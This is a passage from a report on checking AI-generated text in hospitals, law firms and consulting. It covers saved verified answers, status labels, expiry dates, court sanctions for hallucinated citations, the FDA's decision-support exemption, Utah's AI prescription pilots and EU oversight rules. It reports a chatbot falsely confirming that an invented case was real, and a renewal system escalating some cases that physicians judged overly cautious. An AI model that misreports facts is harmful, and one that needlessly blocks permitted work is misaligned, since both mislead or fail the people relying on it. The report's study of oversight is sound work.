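People also seem more willing to check text when their corrections are saved. Experts never responded to 25% of the questions about practical arrangements, compared with 1% of the medical ones. Many of the neglected questions concerned a single patient, such as the time of the next day's operation, so the answers could not be added to the collection to save work later. Sachdeva and colleagues think experts neglected questions partly for this reason and partly because many repeated questions arrived on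 the day before surgery.

The doctors didn't always agree. The chatbot told patients they could wash their hair ten days after the operation, and one doctor verified this. Another corrected it to two weeks, and the surgeon added that version without removing the first. The chatbot then answered "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days", and each doctor kept correcting it to their own preference. Saving text makes advice consistent only if somebody resolves such conflicts. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest separate sections for each doctor's recommendations, or a shared text with blanks that each doctor fills in. With separate sections, the answers a patient gets from one doctor's section are at least consistent.

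### Libraries of verified queries

Data products also save corrected queries. Snowflake's documentation for Cortex Analyst, which answers questions about a company's data, describes a repository in which each entry holds a question, the SQL that answers it, and who verified it and when. The model can use these entries to answer similar questions. Databricks' documentation for its product Genie describes approved queries with parameters, such as a region or a date, and a label that shows users when an answer came from an approved query. There are good reasons to expect such libraries to reduce errors, but independent measurements of how much they do are hard to find.

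For the hospital's readmission report, an analyst would correct the query once so that it counts patients instead of returns, and save it with the age, the year and the number of days as parameters. The manager could then ask about patients over 75 in 2024 without anyone checking new SQL. The analyst could also save the seven invented hospital stays with the answer they should produce, and have the software run the query on them every night, a kind of test that few saved letters allow. If a change to the database breaks the query, the test has a good chance of revealing it before the manager uses the number.

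The main danger is a question that looks like a saved one but means something else. "How many readmissions were there last year?" differs from the saved question by only a few words, but its answer is a count of returns to the hospital, not of patients. The software should display the saved question next to the answer so that the manager can see which question the hospital has verified. If the model changes anything in the saved query except the parameters, the query needs a new check.

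### Outdated sheets and mistaken approvals

Saved text can become outdated even if nobody edits it. Suppose a patient sheet on blood thinners has a 1% chance each month of becoming wrong because the guideline changes. The sheet goes to 50 patients a month, and each wrong copy does damage of 100. A pharmacist rechecks it every T months at a cost of 20 and always notices when it is out of date, so a wrong sheet circulates for T/2 months on average. The checks and the damage then total about 25T + 20/T per month, which is 45 with monthly checks and about 302 with yearly ones. If only 5 patients a month receive the sheet, checking every three months brings the total to about 14 per month, which is lower than with monthly or yearly checks of that same sheet.

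Each sheet should therefore have an expiry date that depends on how many people use it, after which the software stops offering it until someone renews the approval. The software can also record which edition of the guideline the sheet is based on and send the sheet back to the pharmacist when a new edition appears. This is better than waiting for the expiry date, but it misses changes that nobody enters into the system. Newly generated text can also be out of date, because a model's knowledge comes partly from old training text. One of the faulty drafts in Biro and colleagues' simulation contained outdated vaccine advice.

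A sheet that is correct in general can still be wrong for a particular patient. Many blood thinners leave the body more slowly when the kidneys work poorly, so the right day for the last dose depends on a blood test. The best argument for generating new text for each patient is that a model can take the test result into account. It can also adjust the language and level of detail for the reader. But the hospital can get part of this benefit with required fields. The saved sheet leaves a blank for the day of the last dose, and the software won't print the sheet until someone has entered the kidney result and a rule the pharmacist approved has filled in the day. If the result falls outside the range the sheet covers, the software sends the case to a physician.

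An editor who starts from a draft tends to stay close to it, as the notes from Seoul show. There is often little time to counter this for a single letter. For a sheet with thousands of readers, the hospital can justify the time for another pharmacist to list the drugs, doses and days from the guideline without seeing the draft, and then compare the list with the draft. CHECK THIS marks take less work, but they draw attention to the places that somebody expected to be wrong, and an editor may read the rest less carefully.

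The last danger is that someone mistakes a draft for approved text. CataractBot's users received an unverified answer within about ten seconds, while the expert's verdict took more than two and a half hours on average. A patient who asks whether to eat before surgery could act on a wrong answer long before the doctor corrects it. Labeling the answer as unverified helps only if the reader sees the label and can wait. For questions where acting too soon could do harm, the chatbot should hold the answer back and give a phone number.

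Status labels also have to distinguish at least three cases: a model's draft, a draft that somebody has edited, and a text that a named person has compared with its source and approved. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study show why "edited" isn't enough. If someone changes an approved sheet, even to fix a comma, the software should mark it as a draft again until the pharmacist has seen the change. If a model rewrites an approved sheet in simpler words, the new version shouldn't keep the old label, because nobody has checked the new words. The label should be part of the text, because people copy paragraphs into emails, and a label that only appears on the screen isn't copied with them.

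None of the studies above compared the same system with and without expiry dates or labels, so the argument for these features is based on the failures they would prevent, not on a measured effect.

### The discharge letter, in parts

Parts of a discharge letter can be worth saving, even though the whole letter concerns one patient and so has an N of 1. A letter after a heart operation might contain a paragraph on caring for the wound, another on taking the blood thinner, and a list of symptoms for which the patient should return to hospital. These hardly differ between patients. If 500 people a year receive the paragraph on wound care, then with the numbers from the start of this section, one review costs 20 and prevents 250 in damage.

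Leaving these paragraphs out of the individual review also makes it cheaper. In the earlier example, 3% of letters are wrong, an error does 1,000 in damage, and a physician catches 60% of the errors. Reading the whole letter is not quite worth it, because it costs 20 and prevents 18 in damage. If approved paragraphs make up 40% of the letter and contain none of the errors, the physician can read only the other 60%, which costs 12 and still prevents 18 in damage. She must be able to see which paragraphs are approved, and the software must keep the model from altering them.

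The hospital can use required fields for the facts about this patient. The software copies drugs and doses from the prescribing record, and the letter can't go out until the physician has given a reason for each changed dose and named the person who will follow up each pending test result. A blank field makes an omission visible, which a fluent paragraph doesn't. Required fields can't ensure that the physician enters something useful, and she may start typing "as discussed" if there are too many. The hospital should use them only for information whose absence would do harm.

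The remaining part is the account of what happened during the stay, which the model drafts and the physician edits. The trials in Kyoto and Seoul are the most relevant evidence, and they support editing the draft over sending it unread, if only because of the invented splint. The hospital should save the draft along with the signed letter. It should also give the least experienced physicians a second reader, at least until it knows how many planted errors those physicians catch.

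The signed letter is also saved, and a physician or a model will read it as part of the record at the patient's next admission. A splint that nobody applied will then appear in the patient's history. If someone discovers the mistake a month later and corrects the hospital's copy, the software should also send the new version to everyone who received the old one, with the changed sentence marked, and flag any later document that drew on the old one.

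## What do professional rules and laws require?

A physician who signs a discharge letter is responsible for its contents, even if a language model wrote the draft. Rules for lawyers similarly make a named person responsible for the work. Laws on software and data instead govern what a system may do and when a person must be able to step in.

| Rule | Who must check | What counts as a check | Who answers for an error | Can software replace the person? |
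|---|---|---|---|---|
| US court filings | The lawyer who signs | Reading the cited authorities | The lawyer, often also the firm | No |
| English legal research | Any lawyer who relies on it | Comparing it with authoritative sources | The lawyer | No |
| US exemption for medical decision support | Nobody, but the clinician must be able to | Reviewing the basis of a recommendation | The clinician and employer, under malpractice law | No |
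| Utah's prescription pilot | A physician, so far for every renewal | Approving the renewal on the information the AI collected | Unsettled, though the state wants the company to be liable | Planned for later phases |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A competent person chosen by the organisation using the system | Monitoring the system and overriding it if necessary | The supplier and the organisation using it | No, but few outputs need individual review |
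| EU data protection law | A person with authority to change the decision | Weighing the case, not just confirming the output | The organisation responsible for the data | Only under three exceptions |

### The duty to supervise

In July 2024 the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest lawyers' organisation in the US, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but most states base their binding rules on the ABA's model rules.

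The committee applied the existing rules on supervising assistants, which cover secretaries, paralegals and outside contractors. A lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that her assistants' work meets her own professional obligations, and the committee expects similar care with an AI service. Senior lawyers must set a policy on its use and see that staff receive training. The comparison is about who is responsible, so it doesn't allow a lawyer to trust a model as she would a longtime paralegal.

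How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses a model to summarise many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all. She can first compare a smaller set of the summaries with the contracts and, if they are accurate, rely on the rest. The opinion sets no sample size, and finding no errors in twenty summaries would still be compatible with an error rate of nearly 14%.

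Before filing a document in court, a lawyer must review the language model's citations and analysis and correct any mistakes. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge for the time they spend reviewing a draft, which removes one reason to skip the review.

*Professional associations are reasserting AI guidance* (Allen, 2024) describes a stricter duty. It summarises regulators' advice to lawyers, engineers, doctors and accountants as requiring the responsible professional to check every word before using a model's text verbatim. That is accurate for a court brief, but Opinion 512 is more permissive about a lawyer's internal work.

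### What courts don't accept as a check

In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its legal claims. *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) applied this rule to text from ChatGPT. Steven Schwartz had used the chatbot to research an injury claim against an airline, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed a brief citing six decisions that didn't exist. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned whether they existed.

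Since then, lawyers have tried several other substitutes for reading the cases, and courts have rejected them too.

In Louisiana, a law clerk found invented quotations in a draft that a lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

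In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, a lawyer ran his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited didn't exist. He then cited another nonexistent case in his explanation to the court, and one more in a later filing. In February 2026, Judge Katherine Failla entered judgment against his client without a trial. In October, she ordered him to personally pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported the false citations, according to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

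**Using several tools.** A Connecticut lawyer used three AI tools for a filing that contained four false quotations and four misrepresented rulings. *A Spoonful Of Sugar* (Sugar, 2026) reports that the court fined him $3,500 in August and referred him to the state bar. If models share errors, agreement among three of them is weak evidence that a quotation is real.

In an Illinois case, a partner put ChatGPT's text into a brief knowing that other partners would review it. They did, but the lead lawyer told the court that he didn't consider checking the cases part of his final review. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* reports that the court fined the partner $10,000 and the firm $50,000 in December 2025. The firm's policy already required lawyers to review AI output meticulously, and another court had previously sanctioned the same partner for invented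 citations.

In the Illinois case, each lawyer could reasonably assume that someone else had checked. A rule that makes the signer responsible can't prevent this unless the firm also decides who reads the cases.

A program could catch many of these errors by looking up every citation in a database of court decisions. Rule 11 doesn't prohibit this, but the lawyer must still read the cases. Failla held that the *Flycatcher* lawyer would have violated the rule by citing cases he hadn't read, even if the court had believed his whole explanation. Lawyers who use specialised research tools must read the cases too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading tools that retrieve real legal documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. It also describes one state's new court rule, which requires every filing to include verification that the authorities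 it cites exist.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such cases. According to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the US. Sugar reported 1,870 on 11 August, so the database grew by about five cases a day.

The number of cases in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. The database is mostly limited to cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Many of these people represented themselves, so lawyers' professional duties didn't apply to them. The count also leaves out false citations that nobody noticed. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia trial judge signed an order that relied on cases that didn't exist, and the error was discovered only on appeal.

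### The *Ayinde* judgment

In the leading English decision, *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them for a client or in court. These sources include the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' database of judgments and the databases of reputable legal publishers.

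The duty also applies to a lawyer who relies on research that someone else did with AI. The court compared this with relying on a trainee solicitor's work or on an internet search. In the second case, a solicitor had used research that his client had done with AI tools, and many of the authorities didn't exist. Under the court's comparison with a trainee, as under the ABA's with an assistant, the lawyer who uses the work is still responsible for it.

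Mr Ayinde's barrister argued that the council had to house him while it reviewed its decision on his homelessness. She cited a case called *El Gendi*, with the number [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin). No such case exists, and the number belongs to a case about a charity's business rates. A program that only looked up the number would have accepted the citation. To catch the error, it would also have had to compare the number with the name.

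The barrister had also misstated the law. She said a council has a duty to provide accommodation during a review, but the Housing Act gives it only the power to do so. Neither program would have detected this error, so a person had to read the section to find it.

The judge who first heard the case penalised the legal team without proof that AI caused the errors. The New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that he couldn't establish where the five false citations came from, but still referred the team to their regulators and made them pay wasted costs.

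The High Court warned that public criticism alone would rarely be enough in future, and that referral to a regulator would likely be appropriate. A lawyer who submits a citation knowing that it is false, or without honestly believing it to be true, can go to prison for up to two years for contempt of court, but negligence alone isn't contempt. The court started no contempt proceedings against the lawyers in either case, according to the New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025). But it told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures against such errors, and said that courts would ask in future whether they had done so.

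### Can the clinician review the basis?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, and the FDA explains how it applies the exemption in guidance that it last revised in January 2026. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns in data such as heart tracings.
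- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

For the last condition, the FDA recommends telling clinicians in plain language what the software is for, which data it uses, how its method works and how well it did in tests. The software should also show which facts about the patient led to the recommendation and which are missing. The exemption does not cover software for urgent decisions, because the clinician may have no time to review the recommendation. Under the 2026 revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software merely because it gives a single recommendation,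 provided that only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

A system that answers the doctor's question about blood thinners by quoting the hospital's guideline could plausibly qualify, because she can check the quotation against the guideline. A model that recommends a day for the last dose without giving a source probably couldn't, because she would have nothing to review.

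The test concerns only whether a clinician could check the system's answers, so a system can pass even if every doctor who uses it accepts them without looking at the source. A visible source may even encourage this, as happened when the dermatology physicians abandoned correct answers that conflicted with a well-cited wrong one. The exemption is therefore little evidence that the software is safe in daily use. A clinician who follows a bad recommendation from exempt software can still face a malpractice claim.

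Software that makes the decision without a clinician fails the test more clearly. Yet the FDA hasn't tried to stop Utah from piloting such software for prescriptions, and it has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for companies that want to test an AI product. In January 2026 the office made a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a company whose system renews existing prescriptions. The patient answers questions about side effects and changes in health. The system checks the pharmacy record and drug interactions, then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a physician.

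*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) describes a three-phase plan for reviewing prescription renewals. In Phase 1, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In Phase 2, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after it goes out. In Phase 3, clinicians review only a random sample. The company must demonstrate consistent safety before it moves to the next phase.

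Published accounts differ on how many cases this takes. Healthesystems gives 250 patients for Phase 1 and 1,000 for Phase 2, while Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The difference matters because the list contains about 190 drugs. With 250 patients in total, physicians might see only one or two renewals of an average drug before they stopped approving them in advance. Even 250 error-free renewals in one class would only rule out an error rate above about 1.2%.

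As of October 2026, the company still required a physician to approve every renewal in advance, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months as percentages. The table applies those percentages to 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Requests |
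|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 720 |
| – first physician agreed | 655 |
| – first physician wanted more information, second thought the renewal appropriate | 43 |
| – neither thought the renewal appropriate without more information | 22 |
| System escalated the case | 280 |
| – physician agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
| – physician considered it overly cautious | 87 |

If the system had sent its 720 renewals straight to pharmacies, about 3% would have gone out even though two physicians wanted more information. These weren't necessarily errors. The State of Utah describes the risk in the disagreements as generally mild in its slides, and reports that clinicians agreed with the system about as often as with each other.

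But agreement may overstate the system's accuracy. The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected, so they couldn't notice a symptom it hadn't asked about. They also saw the system's recommendation, which can cause automation bias. Only disagreements went to a second physician, so a mistake the first one approved would count as a success. The state has since begun an independent evaluation, which could find some of these mistakes if it uses the patients' full records.

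The main safeguard is the list of drugs, which excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, and adding safeguards for others. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, the system would have to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician after about 90 days. These fixed rules constrain a learned system, and the question about planned procedures covers the risk in the hospital's example, a patient on a blood thinner who needs an operation.

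Officials also used a version of the fallible-colleague argument. They wrote that in many clinics a covering clinician approves a queue of renewals with little review of each patient, and that Utah's pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. They conceded that the comparison is incomplete, because a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and may know them. The comparison is also about how carefully people work rather than how often patients are harmed, and the officials had no precise national data on how thoroughly clinicians review renewals.

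In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused, saying that a physician was reviewing every renewal. That review addresses the objection to Phase 1, but not to the later phases. The American Medical Association also warned that using AI without physician input puts patients at serious risk.

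It was also unclear who would pay if a renewal hurt somebody. Doctronic had malpractice insurance for its system, but its terms of service said the company couldn't be liable for malpractice and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the limit for renewals under the pilot, and the state's slides list changes to the terms among its later improvements. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, considered the contract unclear about the company's accountability. She also warned that a supplier can change a system considerably after approval without facing the same scrutiny.

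In October 2026 Utah let an app from the company Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. A physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, and reviews those for the next 400 weekly, after they go out. After that, a physician spot-checks at least 10% each month. Acne creams are a sensible place to start, because the likely side effects are mild and reversible. But each prescription will carry a clinician's name even when no person wrote it, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

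### Oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest duties for systems classified as high-risk, which include those that rank job applicants, assess whether people can repay a loan, or help judges research the law, as well as many medical devices. Software that only drafts discharge letters or helps a law firm with research is generally not classified as high-risk, so these duties don't apply to most of the professional writing in this field.

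Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. That person must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

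Article 14's provision on awareness of automation bias is unusual in law because it recognises that a reviewer can fail even with full power to intervene. But awareness is a weak protection. Physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on language models still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or require a test of whether they catch any.

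It also doesn't generally require a person to check each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in policing and border control.

An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the law's duties for listed uses, such as hiring and lending, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody explains how to do the overseer's job or who should do it. Article 26 does list what the overseer needs, but it lets the organisation decide how much time the overseer gets for each case, which may matter most.

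### Decisions made solely by software

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This covers refusing a loan, for example, but usually not drafting a letter, because drafting is not itself a decision.

The rule does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, another law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. Stricter conditions apply to health data and other sensitive information.

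Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, a bank's decision is solely automated unless an employee with the authority and competence to change it considers all the relevant data. Having an employee just press "approve" therefore doesn't exempt the bank from the EU's rule on solely automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Adding a verifier model doesn't exempt the bank either, because a decision by two programs is still solely automated.

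### A refund for a consulting report

Unlike lawyers, consultants have no licensing body, so the consequences of errors in their work depend mostly on the contract and the firm's reputation. In 2025, under a contract worth A$440,000, Deloitte's Australian firm wrote a report for the government on a computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

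Deloitte published a corrected version, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's recommendations hadn't changed. That may be true, but the statement would be more reassuring if somebody had shown which recommendations depended on the removed references. An outsider did the check that the firm and its client should have done, and he could do it only because the department had published the report.

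### Blame without control

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies, most of which assume that a person can correct an algorithm's mistakes. He reviewed the evidence and concluded that people mostly can't. In his view, the policies also legitimise faulty systems, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing to the person in charge, and they let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to that person when something goes wrong.

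The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in 2019. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, the operator of an automated system can take the blame that would otherwise fall on its designers.

Utah's reply to its medical board looks like an example of Green's first problem. The state defended the pilot by pointing to physicians' review, although the pilot is meant to reduce that review. The clinicians named on Nolla's prescriptions could face the second problem. If the app selects the wrong cream in a case that nobody sampled for review, the named clinician will have had no chance to prevent the error.

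A common argument for naming a responsible person is that it gives someone a reason to check the output. In *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, Cao (2026) argues that checking survives in legal practice because court sanctions have made skipping it more expensive for lawyers than doing it. In his model, a check is worthwhile when its reliability, multiplied by the value of telling good work from bad, is at least its cost.

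The earlier example of the clerk shows how large a penalty must be to make checking worthwhile. Her letters are 97% likely to be right, a check costs her 20, and she bears only 100 of the 1,000 in damage from a wrong letter. If the check catches every error, it is worthwhile for her when a wrong letter costs her at least 667, so the expected penalty must add 567. If only one wrong letter in ten comes to light, the penalty has to be about 5,670. If her check also misses half the errors, it has to be about 12,330. Beyond some point, it makes more sense to give her a better way of checking than to raise the penalty.

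Cao doesn't measure how many lawyers now check, and the growing number of cases shows that many people still don't check. The growth could also come from wider use of AI or better detection, so it doesn't refute him. His reply is still convincing for citations, because a lawyer can look up a case in minutes and an opponent with every reason to find mistakes will read the brief. A physician who has two minutes for a letter that no opponent will read is in a different position. A heavier penalty could make her refuse the work or write defensively, but it wouldn't give her time to look for omissions.

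Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that the planned human oversight works, and the public would review its case before the algorithm went into use. For the hospital, this would mean testing whether its physicians catch planted errors in the time they actually have. If they don't, the hospital could give them more time, add a checker for doses, or stop using the drafts.

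The physician should still be responsible for what she signs, but the hospital can also name the manager who chose the system and set the number of letters per hour. The English court moved toward this kind of shared responsibility when it warned heads of chambers that courts would ask about their precautions in future. The Illinois court went further and fined the firm five times as much as the partner who had used ChatGPT.
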